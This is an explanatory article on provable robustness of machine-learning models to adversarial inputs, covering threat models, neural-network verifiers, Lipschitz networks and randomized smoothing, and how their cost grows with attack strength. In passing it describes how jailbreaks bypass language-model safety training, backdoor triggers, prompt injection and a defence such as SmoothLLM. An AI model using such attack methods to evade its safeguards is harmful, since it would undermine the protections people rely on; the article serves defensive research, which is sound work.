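# Consistency-based proofs of robustness to adversarial inputs, and how their cost grows with the attack

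## What a consistency-based proof of robustness claims

A machine learning model is robust when its answers hold up even if someone chooses its inputs to make it fail. Researchers can test for robustness by attacking the model, or they can try to prove it. One family of proofs compares a model's answers on many variants of an input, or several models' answers on the same input, and shows that enough of them agree that no attack of the permitted kind could have changed the verdict. Each variant requires another run, and a stronger attacker usually means more variants. Whether such a proof is useful against a serious attacker depends on how quickly the number of runs grows.

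To state this exactly, we treat the model as a function. An image classifier takes a grid of pixel values and returns one label from a fixed list. A language model takes a text of any length and returns a probability distribution over possible replies, and the software around it draws one reply from that distribution. Proving things about the language model is much harder, because the set of replies is enormous and people disagree about which of them are harmful. A common simplification is to consider only whether a reply is harmful. The language model and whatever judges its replies then form a classifier with two labels.

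An adversarial input is one chosen to make a model answer wrongly or harmfully. The classic example for image classifiers is a photograph whose pixels an attacker has changed by amounts too small to see, causing the classifier to return a different label. For language models, it is usually a jailbreak, a prompt that bypasses the model's safety training, for example by wrapping the request in a story or adding a string of odd characters.

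### Surviving attacks and holding a certificate

No model can withstand an attacker who may do anything. If the attacker may replace a picture of a cat with a picture of a dog, the classifier should answer "dog". Every claim of robustness therefore comes with a threat model, which states what the attacker may know and do. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues, 2025) describes the attacker in terms of knowledge, constraints and computational effort. Knowledge ranges from "no-box", where the attacker has no direct access to the model, to "white-box", where the attacker has the model's weights and the details of the defence. Evaluators mostly assume the white-box case, because it permits the strongest attacks and because a defence that depends on secrecy fails once the secret is out. The constraint is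 usually a budget ε, the maximum distance allowed between the altered input and the original.

Once the threat model is fixed, robustness at an input x can be measured by a number, δ*(x). If C(x) is the set of inputs an attacker may turn x into, and d measures how far apart two answers are, then δ*(x) is the largest value of d(f(x), f(x′)) over every x′ in C(x). For a classifier, d can be 0 if the labels match and 1 if they differ, so δ*(x) = 0 means no permitted attack changes the label. Computing δ*(x) exactly is NP-hard in most practical cases, so no known method avoids exponentially growing work on the worst instances.

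People therefore bound δ*(x) from two sides. A successful attack finds one bad x′, which gives a lower bound. A certificate, a proof that no attack within the threat model changes the answer, gives an upper bound. A failed attack gives neither, which is the problem with empirical robustness, where the evidence is that a defence survived the attacks its designers tried. A real attacker may try something else. Schwinn and colleagues note that later evaluations found most heuristic defences for image models flawed, often using standard attacks that already existed when the defence appeared. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, describe such defences as best responses to particular attacks, which a single undefended route can defeat. The research nonprofit FAR.AI wrote in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) that it knew of no machine-learning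 system solving a non-trivial problem that had ever withstood a well-resourced attack.

Certificates avoid that cycle, but certified models are less accurate. The usual measure is certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that a model answers correctly and with a certificate at a stated attack size. FAR.AI's example was DensePure, then a leading certified method for ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs. Its certified accuracy was 77.8% at one attack size and 54.6% at three times that size. The best uncertified model of the time labelled 91.0% of unaltered images correctly. A certificate also covers only the attacks in its threat model. Cullen and colleagues point out that a certificate for small pixel changes need not cover a rotated image.

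### A family of checks, a covering claim and a bridge

Suppose a warehouse door has three sensors, each reporting "open" or "shut", and an attacker can corrupt any one of them without the guard knowing which. A guard who believes the majority will always be right, because the other two sensors still report the truth.

The same reasoning shows that 2k + 1 sensors are enough when the attacker can corrupt up to k of them, because at least k + 1 remain uncorrupted, which is a majority. With only 2k sensors, the argument fails. If the door is shut, the attacker can make k sensors report "open" while the other k correctly report "shut". The guard would see the same readings if the door were open and the attacker had corrupted the sensors that report "shut".

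Every consistency argument has the same parts as this one. The first is a family of checks, which are evaluations whose answers the defender compares with each other. Here, the checks are the sensor readings. For a neural network, they might be runs on noisy copies of an image, runs on copies with one region masked, the outputs of several models that learned different rules from the same data, or responses to several questions whose answers must be consistent.

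The next claim, the covering claim, is that enough checks stay unaffected under any permitted attack. With n checks, there is a number m such that, for every attack in the threat model, at least m of the checks return what they would have returned without the attack. For the sensors, n = 2k + 1 and m = k + 1. The defender chooses the family of checks first, the attacker then picks the worst attack knowing the family, and at least m checks must still be unaffected.

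The last part connects agreement among the answers to the correctness of the final answer. In the warehouse, this connection is the assumption that an honest sensor is never mistaken, but real sensors and models do make mistakes. If up to j honest sensors can err on their own, at most k + j votes are wrong, and the majority is guaranteed to be right only with at least 2(k + j) + 1 sensors. Many certificates omit this part and prove only that the verdict would have been the same without the attack. Cullen and colleagues observe that a classifier that returns the same label for every input is certified everywhere, even though it is useless.

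In practice, the covering claim is the part of the argument most likely to be weaker than it looks, because it is tempting to assume it. SmoothLLM is a defence against jailbreaks that randomly alters characters in copies of a prompt and aggregates the model's responses. Its original guarantee depended on the premise that an adversarial prompt stops working whenever k or more of its characters change. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) tested this premise on two kinds of attack and found that success rates decayed exponentially with the number of altered characters instead of dropping abruptly to zero. The paper derives a new bound from a weaker premise, that an attack fails with probability at least 1 − ε when k or more characters change. This premise fits the measurements better, but it is still about attacks that have already been collected, and it need not hold for a new jailbreak that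 tolerates spelling mistakes.

Shared weaknesses do similar damage. If three sensors run on one power cable, an attacker who can reach the cable can affect all three at once. *Computational Complexity Theory*, a research agenda of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), raises the same problem for evidence in general. Pieces of evidence that look independent can come from a single source, and the biases of human judges are strongly correlated. The number of agreeing answers is therefore weak evidence unless we know how many of them a single attack could change together.

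### Abstention and the two ways to be wrong

Some defences can abstain (decline to answer) when the checks disagree. If the guard acts only when all the sensors agree, k + 1 sensors are enough against k corrupted ones, because at least one is uncorrupted and so a unanimous report must be true. With three sensors, the guard can then tolerate two corrupted ones, whereas the majority rule tolerated only one. But an attacker can stop the guard from getting any answer by corrupting a single sensor.

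Cullen and colleagues give the formal version used in one line of certification research. Any two inputs within distance ε of each other must receive the same answer, or at least one must receive ⊥ (abstention). A model that always abstains meets this requirement, and almost any defence looks excellent if only its rate of accepting bad inputs (answering wrongly, or letting a jailbreak through) is reported. A defence that may abstain therefore also needs a reported rate of refusing good inputs.

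Adding checks can make the second error worse. Suppose any single check can veto an answer, and each wrongly rejects 1% of honest inputs, independently of the others. One check refuses 1 honest user in 100. Twenty checks refuse about 18 in 100, since 0.99^20 ≈ 0.82. A larger family of checks therefore turns away more honest users as well as taking more computing time. AISI's *Learning Theory* agenda lists a version of this trade-off as an open problem: whether a method for overseeing AI systems can abstain on unsafe questions and still guarantee a limited loss of usefulness.

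### Measuring the attack and the cost of meeting it

The computation a consistency defence needs is the number of checks times the computation per check. How this grows as attacks become more complex depends on what "more complex" means, and it can mean at least three things.

Extent is how much the attack changes, measured by the number of corrupted sensors, altered pixels or inserted words, or by the distance ε. Most existing certificates use extent.

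Description is the length of the shortest instructions that would produce a successful attack. Its mathematical ideal is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a given object. No algorithm can compute this in general, but any encoding of the object gives an upper bound. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (Lamb, Torr and Rudner, 2026) uses such bounds for models, as discussed below. An attack can be large in extent but short in description, or the reverse. "Invert every pixel" changes the whole image but takes three words to state. A suffix of 20 random tokens from a vocabulary of 131,072 leaves the rest of the prompt unchanged but takes 340 bits to specify, 17 for each token.

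Computation measures how much work it takes to find the attack. A model may contain a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that one particular trigger sets off. If the trigger is a random string of 128 bits, it is short, but someone who doesn't know it would need about 2^127 guesses on average. Whoever planted the trigger needs no guesses, so this measure makes sense only alongside a statement of what the attacker knows. Even without a planted trigger, finding an attack can take much less computation than training the model did. FAR.AI's researchers trained an opponent for the Go program KataGo with less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo itself. The opponent won 97% of its games against a superhuman version of KataGo.

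The computation a defence needs may depend on the complexity of the attack, measured by some number k. If it is constant in k, the defender can fix the amount once, and it will be enough for stronger attackers of that type. If it is polynomial, growing like k or k², the defender needs more each time the attacker improves but can plausibly keep up. If it is exponential, say 2^k checks, the defence is infeasible beyond small k. At k = 10, the sensor rule needs 21 checks and an exponential defence needs 1,024. At k = 40, the sensor rule needs 81 and the exponential defence about 1.1 trillion. At a tenth of a second per check, the checks at k = 40 would take about eight seconds for the sensor rule and 3,500 years for the exponential defence. The defender must also check every input, including those that aren't attacks, while the attacker may need to succeed only once.

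The number of checks needed to try every possible attack can grow exponentially with the length of the attack's description. Up to 2^(b+1) − 1 attacks can be described in at most b bits, which is already about two million at b = 20. A good covering claim makes it unnecessary to check each attack separately. For example, an attacker could corrupt any of 352,716 different sets of ten sensors out of 21, but the guard handles them all by taking a majority vote of the 21 readings.

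### Related questions on AISI's agenda

AISI's research agendas belong to its Alignment Project, which funds research. *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* (UK Department for Science, Innovation & Technology, 2026) reports that the fund had about £27 million available in February 2026 and made its first grants to 60 projects. The part of the learning-theory agenda on worst-case robustness lists four groups of questions for which AISI says it is not aware of prior work. These questions are closely related to how the resources a defence needs grow with the attack.

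One question is how to bound the severity of a failure, from a typo in a discharge note to a hundredfold overdose, in terms of the adversary's influence. Another is how much extra data, or how large a change to the model's parameters, would provably rule out an adversarial string discovered after deployment, without retraining from scratch. A third is how many malicious examples it takes to force a given error rate through prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in text that the model reads. The fourth is whether having a model criticise and verify its own output provably enlarges the set of inputs on which it is safe, and whether one can give "a PAC-Bayes or compressive bound on remaining jailbreak probability".

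Under PAC ("probably approximately correct") bounds of this type, if a model makes few errors on a sample and has a short description relative to the size of that sample, then with high probability its error rate on new cases from the same source is also low. Lamb and colleagues come close to what AISI asks for. They fine-tuned models that judge whether a language model's replies are safe, compressed the resulting changes (in one configuration from 576 bits to 80), and bounded the judges' error rates. On BeaverTails, a data set of about 300,000 examples, the bound was between 16.9% and 22.6% at 95% confidence, while a standard fine-tuning method gave only the trivial bound of 100%.

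This is a bound on an average, and it holds for prompts and replies from the same distribution as the sample. That sample may include adversarial prompts, but an attacker who studies the judge and then writes new ones changes the distribution, and Lamb and colleagues exclude such changes from their guarantee. AISI wants worst-case results for the same reason, since an average is of little use if an attacker can force the model into rare but unsafe states.

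In *Lumos*, Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues (2025) argue that statistical guarantees are the strongest attainable for deployed language models, because some failures are inevitable in so vast a space of inputs. Their tool draws random prompts from a distribution the tester specifies and computes a confidence interval for the rate of bad behaviour. They report with 95% confidence that Qwen-3 (4B) has at least a 24% chance of revealing private email information under the adversarial prompts they specified. Such a result is good evidence that a model is unsafe, but a low rate would be much weaker evidence of safety because the tester, not the attacker, chose the distribution.

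There may also be a limit to how low any bound of the kind AISI wants can go. In *Mission Impossible*, Su, Kempe and Ullrich (2024) split a prompt into a concept (what it is about) and a query (how the request is worded), let the attacker vary only the query, and derive a lower bound on the probability of a jailbreak. They conclude that safety training cannot prevent jailbreaks altogether. Their conclusion depends on the assumption that this training makes harmful replies less likely without removing them from what the model can produce.

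## Proving from the weights that nearby inputs get the same answer

Even for small images, a neighbourhood contains too many inputs to check one by one that a classifier gives them all the same answer. An image from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of colour photographs in ten classes, consists of 3,072 whole numbers from 0 to 255. If an attacker may raise or lower each number by one or leave it unchanged, there are up to 3^3072 variants, a number with 1,466 digits.

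A defender who has the model's weights can use a single calculation to bound the model's answers on a whole set of inputs, instead of running each variant separately. This is possible because the weights determine how each layer transforms its inputs. Each calculation counts as one check.

### Distance and margin

Researchers usually define the neighbourhood with one of two distances, after scaling pixel values to run from 0 to 1. The L∞ distance between two images is the largest change in any single pixel value. The L2 distance is the straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. An L∞ budget of 2/255 lets the attacker move all 3,072 values by up to two steps of 1/255 each. An L2 budget of 36/255 lets them move one value by 36 steps, or all of them by about two thirds of a step. Results in the two distances aren't directly comparable, because an L2 certificate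 would need a radius of about 111/255 to cover every change that an L∞ budget of 2/255 permits.

A classifier computes a score f_j(x) for every label j and returns the label with the highest score. If it gives x the label c, the margin at a nearby input x′ is m(x′) = f_c(x′) − max f_j(x′), where the maximum is over all labels j other than c. The proof must show that m(x′) > 0 for every x′ within distance ε of x.

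A verifier (a program that looks for such proofs) needs only a positive lower bound on the smallest margin, not its exact value. Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023), in *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?*, call a certifier sound if it never certifies an input that an attacker could exploit. A complete certifier also certifies every robust input, so if it doesn't certify an input, an adversarial input exists. Most fast methods are sound but incomplete.

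### A network that always returns 0.5

Many of the networks in this literature alternate weighted sums with the ReLU function, which returns its input if positive and 0 otherwise. A simple example is a network with one input x and two neurons, a and b, which both compute ReLU(x). Its score is 0.5 + a − b, and we want to prove that the score stays positive when x is within ε of 0. Since a and b are always equal, the score is 0.5 for every x.

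Interval bound propagation keeps only a lower and an upper bound for each neuron. If ε = 0.4, a and b each lie between 0 and 0.4, so the score is at least 0.5 + 0 − 0.4 = 0.1, and the certificate succeeds. If ε = 0.6, the same calculation gives −0.1, and the certificate fails. This bound allows a to be 0 while b is 0.6. That can't happen because both neurons depend on the same x, but the intervals don't include that dependence.

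Linear bound propagation keeps some of this dependence by bounding each ReLU with straight lines in x instead of fixed numbers. For x between −ε and ε, ReLU(x) is at most (x + ε)/2 and at least αx, for any α from 0 to 1. With α = 1/2, a − b is at least x/2 − (x + ε)/2 = −ε/2. The score is therefore at least 0.5 − ε/2, which certifies every ε below 1. With α = 0, the bound is only 0.5 − ε, which is no better than intervals.

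Splitting on the sign of x gives the exact score. If x is negative, both neurons return 0 and the score is 0.5. If x is positive, both return x and the score is 0.5 + x − x, which is again 0.5. In the positive case, we have to keep x as a symbol so that the two x terms cancel. With plain intervals, x between 0 and 0.6 would still give a lower bound of −0.1.

### Why the number of cases can double with each neuron

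A neuron is unstable if its weighted sum can be positive for some inputs in the neighbourhood and negative for others. Once we fix the sign of every unstable neuron, the network becomes a linear function of its input, and linear programming finds the smallest margin quickly. With k unstable neurons, there are up to 2^k ways to fix the signs.

Some combinations of signs may be impossible. In the example, the two neurons always have the same sign, so only two of the four combinations occur. Having few inputs also limits the number of combinations. With two inputs, 39 first-layer neurons can produce at most 781 combinations, whereas with 3,072 pixel values as inputs, they can produce all 2^39.

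A larger ε makes more neurons unstable. Under an L∞ attack, the weighted sum z of a first-layer neuron can shift by at most ε times the sum of the absolute values of its weights, so the neuron is unstable only when |z| is smaller than that. Suppose the first layer has 1,000 neurons, with z spread evenly between −1 and 1, and each neuron's absolute weights sum to 10. About 39 neurons are unstable at ε = 1/255, and about 78 at 2/255. Doubling ε doubles the number of unstable neurons, k, which squares the number of possible cases, from about 550 billion to 3 × 10^23. Wider ranges in one layer also produce wider ranges in the next.

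Katz and colleagues, who introduced an exact verifier in *Reluplex* (2017), proved that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete, so the exponential worst case mentioned earlier applies to them. Logic puzzles can be turned into networks, which shows why. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), describes a test set made this way. Each test starts from a list of clauses, such as "p or q or not r", that must all be true. With 1 for true and 0 for false, a neuron that computes ReLU(r − p − q) is positive only when this clause is false. One neuron per clause and two per variable are enough, so a puzzle with 100 variables and 500 clauses needs 700 hidden neurons. A verifier that settled every such network quickly would also solve every such puzzle quickly, which no known algorithm does.

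Exact verifiers are designed to avoid the worst case. Reluplex extends the simplex algorithm, a standard procedure for linear constraints. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) explains that the algorithm lets a neuron's input and output be temporarily inconsistent, repairs the inconsistencies as it runs, and splits on a neuron's sign only when necessary. Mixed-integer programming gives each unstable neuron a switch d that is either 0 or 1. If the neuron's sum z lies between l and u, its output a must satisfy a ≥ 0, a ≥ z, a ≤ ud and a ≤ z − l(1 − d). These constraints force a = z when d = 1 and a = 0 when d = 0. A general-purpose solver then searches over the switch values.

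Katz and colleagues tested Reluplex on ACAS Xu, a prototype system that advises aircraft how to avoid collisions. Each of its networks takes five numbers as input and has 300 neurons. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) reported that Reluplex could take several hours to find the smallest successful attack on one input to a network this size. Mixed-integer solvers could handle medium-sized networks, but they were much slower on normally trained networks than on ones trained to be easy to bound.

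### The limit of bounding one neuron at a time

Bounding methods give up exactness to avoid the search over signs. They replace the bent graph of ReLU with a larger convex region (one with no dents), which is easier to optimise over. For a neuron whose sum runs from l to u, the smallest such region is a triangle with corners at (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u).

Salman and colleagues showed that a large family of methods can't give a tighter bound than using this triangle for every neuron. The family includes interval and linear propagation, as well as methods that solve the dual, a reformulation of the same optimisation problem. In the tiny network, the triangle allows a = 0 and b = ε/2 at x = 0, so no method in the family can prove a bound above 0.5 − ε/2. None of them can certify ε = 1, although the score never changes.

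To test this in practice, the researchers spent more than 22 CPU-years computing the best possible triangle bounds for networks trained on CIFAR-10 and on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The certified radii were only slightly larger than those from an existing method that needs less computation. The smallest attacks found were consistently 1.5 to 5 times larger than the certified radii. Weak attacks might explain part of that gap, but the triangle bounds also did little to close the gap between the certified error rates and the true error rates that an exact solver had computed.

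The barrier applies only to methods that relax each neuron separately, given the range of its weighted sum. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) avoided it by relating a neuron's output to its individual inputs instead of only to their sum, and the resulting fast algorithm produced tighter bounds than the best possible triangle bounds. But continuing to tighten the relaxation requires heavy computation, because finding the tightest one for an entire network is no easier than the original problem.

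### Branch and bound

The most successful verifiers combine quickly computed bounds with splitting. A branch-and-bound verifier first bounds the margin over the whole neighbourhood. If the bound isn't positive, the verifier picks an unstable neuron, splits the problem by that neuron's sign, and bounds each half again. It drops a part once the bound there is positive, and it stops if it finds a real adversarial input. For the tiny network with ε = 2, linear propagation gives a bound of 0.5 − 1 = −0.5, and a single split is then enough to finish the check. In the worst case the verifier must still check 2^k sign patterns, but one positive bound can cover millions of them at once.

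α,β-CROWN, a verifier of this type, tunes the slopes of its linear bounds (the α above), feeds the sign constraints from each split back into the bounds, and processes many parts at once on a graphics processor. It came first in the field's annual competition in 2026 and also the year before, when Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, described a new step for discarding settled regions. Its developers claimed that this step cut running time by more than half on one class of control problems.

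Verification has become much faster on the ACAS Xu benchmark. Its 186 standard properties originally took between seconds and days each to check, and some checks never finished. In 2026, three tools proved or disproved all 186 within a limit of 116 seconds per property. One of them, α,β-CROWN, proved 139 and found counterexamples to the other 47. It took between 1.5 and 2.4 seconds on each of the first ten in the published table. SuperSimple, which used attacks and linear bounds but no branching, proved 54.

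The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. α,β-CROWN settled all 18 questions about VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, though some of those questions let the attacker change only one pixel. On two small vision transformers with at most 76,000 parameters, it proved 123 of 200 properties at an L∞ distance of 1/255, with a limit of 100 seconds each. Transformers contain operations that are more complicated than ReLU and harder to bound. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200, but the test's designers had removed the images on which their attacks succeeded, so the test was unlikely to expose a false proof. They had also removed the images that simple bounds could certify, so the fraction of properties proved isn't a certified accuracy.

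Two networks that compute the same function can differ in how hard they are to verify. ReluSplitter, another source of competition problems, rewrites a network into an equivalent one with more unstable neurons. The two leading tools solved all 120 problems in this set, while SuperSimple solved 43%.

The best figures for certified accuracy in the 2026 report come from six classifiers trained to be easy to verify. Kaulen ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each classifier, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. TinyImageNet is a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 classes.

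| Data and L∞ distance | Network | Accuracy on unaltered images | Certified accuracy | Unresolved after 1,000 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CNN-7 | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CNN-7 | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | CNN-7 | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |
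| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

Because some images are unresolved, we can tell which network is easier to certify but not which is more robust. If all the unresolved images are robust, the wide network's true robust accuracy at 2/255 is nearly 75%, and the narrower one's is nearly 73%. Altogether, 2,994 of the 60,000 runs hit the time limit, using almost 35 days of computing without an answer.

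Fewer runs timed out at 8/255 than at 2/255, even though a larger ε can only add unstable neurons in a fixed network. Each distance was tested on a different network trained for that distance, and training for 8/255 probably left fewer neurons near the point where their sign changes. It also lowered ordinary accuracy by about 26 percentage points.

The competition also applies these methods to text, on a very small scale. The safeNLP test uses classifiers with 128 hidden neurons, which read 30 numbers that a separate language model has computed from a sentence. The two leading tools settled all 1,080 properties, proving 418 and refuting 662. Each proof covers a box of such numbers but not the language model that produced them.

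A bug in the verifier's code can also make a certificate wrong. The SoundnessBench test set contains planted adversarial inputs that standard attacks rarely find, and even α,β-CROWN received one penalty on it for a wrong answer. NeuralSAT, which placed fourth in the main track, had 94 results that were incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample. Vibecheck, which placed second, had none, although its developers built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool. The organisers hope eventually to require verifiers to output proofs that other programs can check.

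### Networks whose outputs can't change quickly

Designing the network differently can remove the need for a search. A function has Lipschitz constant K if moving its input by a distance r moves its output by at most Kr. If a classifier chooses between two labels by the sign of a score f(x), that sign can't change within a distance |f(x)|/K of x. With more labels, suppose K is the constant for the whole list of scores in L2 distance. The difference between two scores can then change by at most √2·K·r, so the certified radius is m(x)/(√2·K). With K = 1 and a margin m(x) of 0.2, the radius is 0.141, or about 36/255. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) covers the same argument for other distances.

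Certifying an input takes a single forward pass, which gives the margin, as Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) point out in *Lipschitz Thinking*. The amount of computation per input therefore doesn't grow with ε. The defender's main work is to obtain a network with a small K and prove that K is small.

The usual proof multiplies the layers' constants, because a composition of functions stretches distances by at most the product of the functions' constants. This bound can be very loose. In the tiny network, copying x to two neurons stretches distances by a factor of √2, the ReLUs by at most 1, and the final subtraction by at most √2. The product is 2, so the certified radius is 0.5/2 = 0.25, which is smaller than the radius from the interval method even though the network's true constant is 0.

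Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, avoid most of this slack by building networks from operations that preserve distances or nearly do. Their weight matrices are orthogonal, so they rotate or reflect a vector without changing its length. The network replaces ReLU with the absolute value of some of its numbers, which never increases a distance. It shifts some channels by one position to mix information between neighbouring pixels. *LipNeXt* proves that a convolution (a sliding weighted sum) on a single channel with wrap-around edges preserves all distances only if it is a shift of this kind, possibly with the sign reversed. Each layer's constant is therefore at most 1, and so is the product of these constants, however deep the network.

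| Data | Parameters | L2 distance | Accuracy on unaltered images | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, with extra synthetic images | 512 million | 36/255 | 92.7% | 81.7% |
| CIFAR-10, with extra synthetic images | 512 million | 108/255 | 92.7% | 55.8% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 256 million | 36/255 | 45.5% | 35.0% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 256 million | 108/255 | 45.5% | 18.0% |
| ImageNet | 2 billion | 36/255 | 57.0% | 41.2% |
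| ImageNet | 2 billion | 1 | 41.0% | 22.4% |

The two ImageNet rows come from separate models, each trained for its own distance. Increasing the distance about sevenfold lowered ordinary accuracy by 16 percentage points and nearly halved certified accuracy. In trials on 400 ImageNet classes at a distance of 1, widening the network from 1,024 to 4,096 channels raised certified accuracy from 22.9% to 30.0%. Doubling the depth from 64 to 128 layers made no difference.

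Mangal and colleagues argue that certification doesn't have to reduce accuracy. If images with different labels are far enough apart, some classifier is accurate and robust, and can be certified with little computation through its Lipschitz constant. But training may not find that classifier. The ImageNet model trained for 36/255 still mislabels 43% of unaltered pictures, compared with 9% for the uncertified model that FAR.AI cited.

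Even so, *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) places Lipschitz networks among the two leading approaches for L2 attacks. The other approach, certificates based on random noise, typically needs thousands of runs per image. Language models are harder to certify with Lipschitz methods because they rely on attention, an operation that sets how much each part of the input influences the others. *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) excluded attention-based networks from its experiments because standard attention layers aren't Lipschitz-continuous, which means there is no finite K from which to compute a radius. LipNeXt uses other design features from transformers but leaves attention out.

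### Shorter proofs from understanding the network

Interval bounds failed on the tiny network because they did not account for two neurons computing the same thing. Noticing this would have allowed a one-line proof. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross et al., 2024) uses this kind of understanding to shorten proofs about one-layer transformers that return the largest of K numbers. It proves lower bounds on a model's accuracy over all lists of K numbers, which is a different guarantee from a certificate for the neighbourhood of one input.

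Running the model on every list gives its exact accuracy, but the number of lists grows exponentially with their length, K. With 64 possible numbers and K = 4, there are about 16.8 million. A shorter proof can use an explanation of how the model works, for instance that attention selects the largest number and other weights copy it to the output. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the general method as a program that takes the model's weights and an explanation and returns a worst-case bound on performance. It is hard to get a tight bound from a short computation, because a proof that skips part of the model's computation must allow for the worst case in that part. Gross and colleagues found preliminary evidence that better understanding of the model eases this conflict, since it allowed shorter proofs and more faithful explanations gave tighter bounds.

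The main obstacle was what they call "compounding structureless errors". These are small irregularities in the weights that the explanation can't account for and that have no pattern a proof could use. Suppose 100 of them each shift a score by 0.01 up or down. If the directions are independent, the total shift is typically about 0.1, but a worst-case proof has to allow for 1. Although their models had only one layer and lacked several standard components of a language model, the researchers could do little to shorten the part of the proof about copying the number to the output. They suggest that future work might replace worst-case bounds with heuristic estimates of typical behaviour. Such estimates could make proofs about larger models feasible, but they would have the same weakness against an attacker as average-case bounds.

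## Voting over noisy copies of an input

Unlike the methods above, which inspect the network's weights, randomized smoothing only requires running the network, so it works on models of any size or design. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) proved the guarantee that most later work builds on.

The method turns any classifier f into a new classifier g. To classify an image x, it makes many copies of x, adds fresh Gaussian (bell-curve) noise of standard deviation σ to every pixel value, and runs f on each copy. g(x) is the label that f is most likely to return on such a copy. The certificate applies to g, and f may be as vulnerable to adversarial inputs as before.

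The noise is far larger than the attacks it protects against. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels, the usual size for ImageNet, has 150,528 values. At σ = 0.5 the noise typically has an L2 length of about 194, while the certified radii are below 2. But the noise points in a random direction, so its component along any single direction, including the attacker's, is typically only about σ. The protection therefore depends on the length of the attack relative to σ.

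### How far an attack can shift the vote

Suppose f returns the label c on a share p of the noisy copies of x, where p is more than half. An attacker moves x by a distance r, and the noisy copies move with it. Some copies now land where f returns a different label. Since we know nothing about f except p, we have to find the worst f consistent with p.

The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a result from statistical testing, identifies the worst f. The lemma uses the ratio, at each point, of the noisy copies' probability density after the attack to their density before it. With two Gaussian clouds of equal width, this ratio depends only on how far the point lies in the direction of the attack, and increases with that distance. The worst f returns c where the ratio is lowest and another label everywhere else, so its boundary is a flat surface at right angles to the attack.

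Let Φ(z) be the share of a bell curve that lies below z standard deviations, and Φ⁻¹ its inverse. For c to win a share p of the copies, the boundary must be at a distance σΦ⁻¹(p) from x. The attack brings the centre of the cloud closer to the boundary by r, which leaves c with a share of Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ). This is more than half as long as r is less than

R = σΦ⁻¹(p),

which is the certified radius. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, R is 1.16. An attack of length 1 could cut the winning share from 99% to 63%, but no further. The attacker may know f and σ and have unlimited computing power, because the proof covers every attack shorter than R.

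Cohen and colleagues also proved that nobody can certify a larger radius from p alone, because for every longer attack there is some f with the same p that would fail. For a particular f, the certified radius can be much smaller than the true one. The tiny network from the previous section never changes its label, but smoothing always certifies a finite radius for it, because a finite number of agreeing copies can't prove that p is exactly 1.

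The formula above groups all the other labels together. A more general version uses the runner-up's share q: R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q)). *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) points out that this version can certify an input even if the winning label has less than half the votes. With shares of 45% and 10%, for example, the radius is 0.58σ, whereas the simpler formula certifies no radius. Cohen and colleagues found that most of the votes that didn't go to the winning label went to a single runner-up, so they used the simpler formula.

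### The number of copies

For a neural network, p can only be estimated by sampling. Cohen and colleagues used 100 noisy copies to guess the winning label and another 100,000 to find a lower bound on its share. They set the confidence at 99.9%, so the procedure has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of returning too large a radius.

In the best case, all n copies agree. The lower bound is then p = 0.001^(1/n), because a label with a smaller true share would win all n votes less than once in 1,000 tries. The next table shows how many agreeing copies each radius requires. The times assume 110 seconds per 100,000 copies on one graphics card, the speed reported for ImageNet in 2019.

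| Certified radius | Copies needed if all agree | Time per image |
|---|---|---|
| 1σ | 40 | 0.04 seconds |
| 2σ | 301 | 0.3 seconds |
| 3σ | about 5,100 | 6 seconds |
| 4σ | about 218,000 | 4 minutes |
| 5σ | about 24 million | 7 hours |
| 6σ | about 7 billion | 89 days |

With 100,000 copies, the largest radius that can be certified is about 3.8σ. To certify a radius R, the defender must show that f errs on a share of the copies no larger than 1 − Φ(R/σ), the tail of the standard bell curve beyond R/σ. For large R/σ, this share is roughly exp(−R²/2σ²), apart from a factor that changes slowly. Ruling out errors that rare takes a number of copies roughly proportional to exp(R²/2σ²). At fixed σ, the number of copies therefore grows faster than exponentially with the size of the attack.

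More copies also help only if f is reliable enough. A 5σ certificate requires f to be right on all but one in 3.5 million noisy copies. If 1% of 100,000 copies disagree, the certified radius drops from 3.8σ to 2.3σ, and even infinitely many copies at the same error rate would raise it only to 2.33σ.

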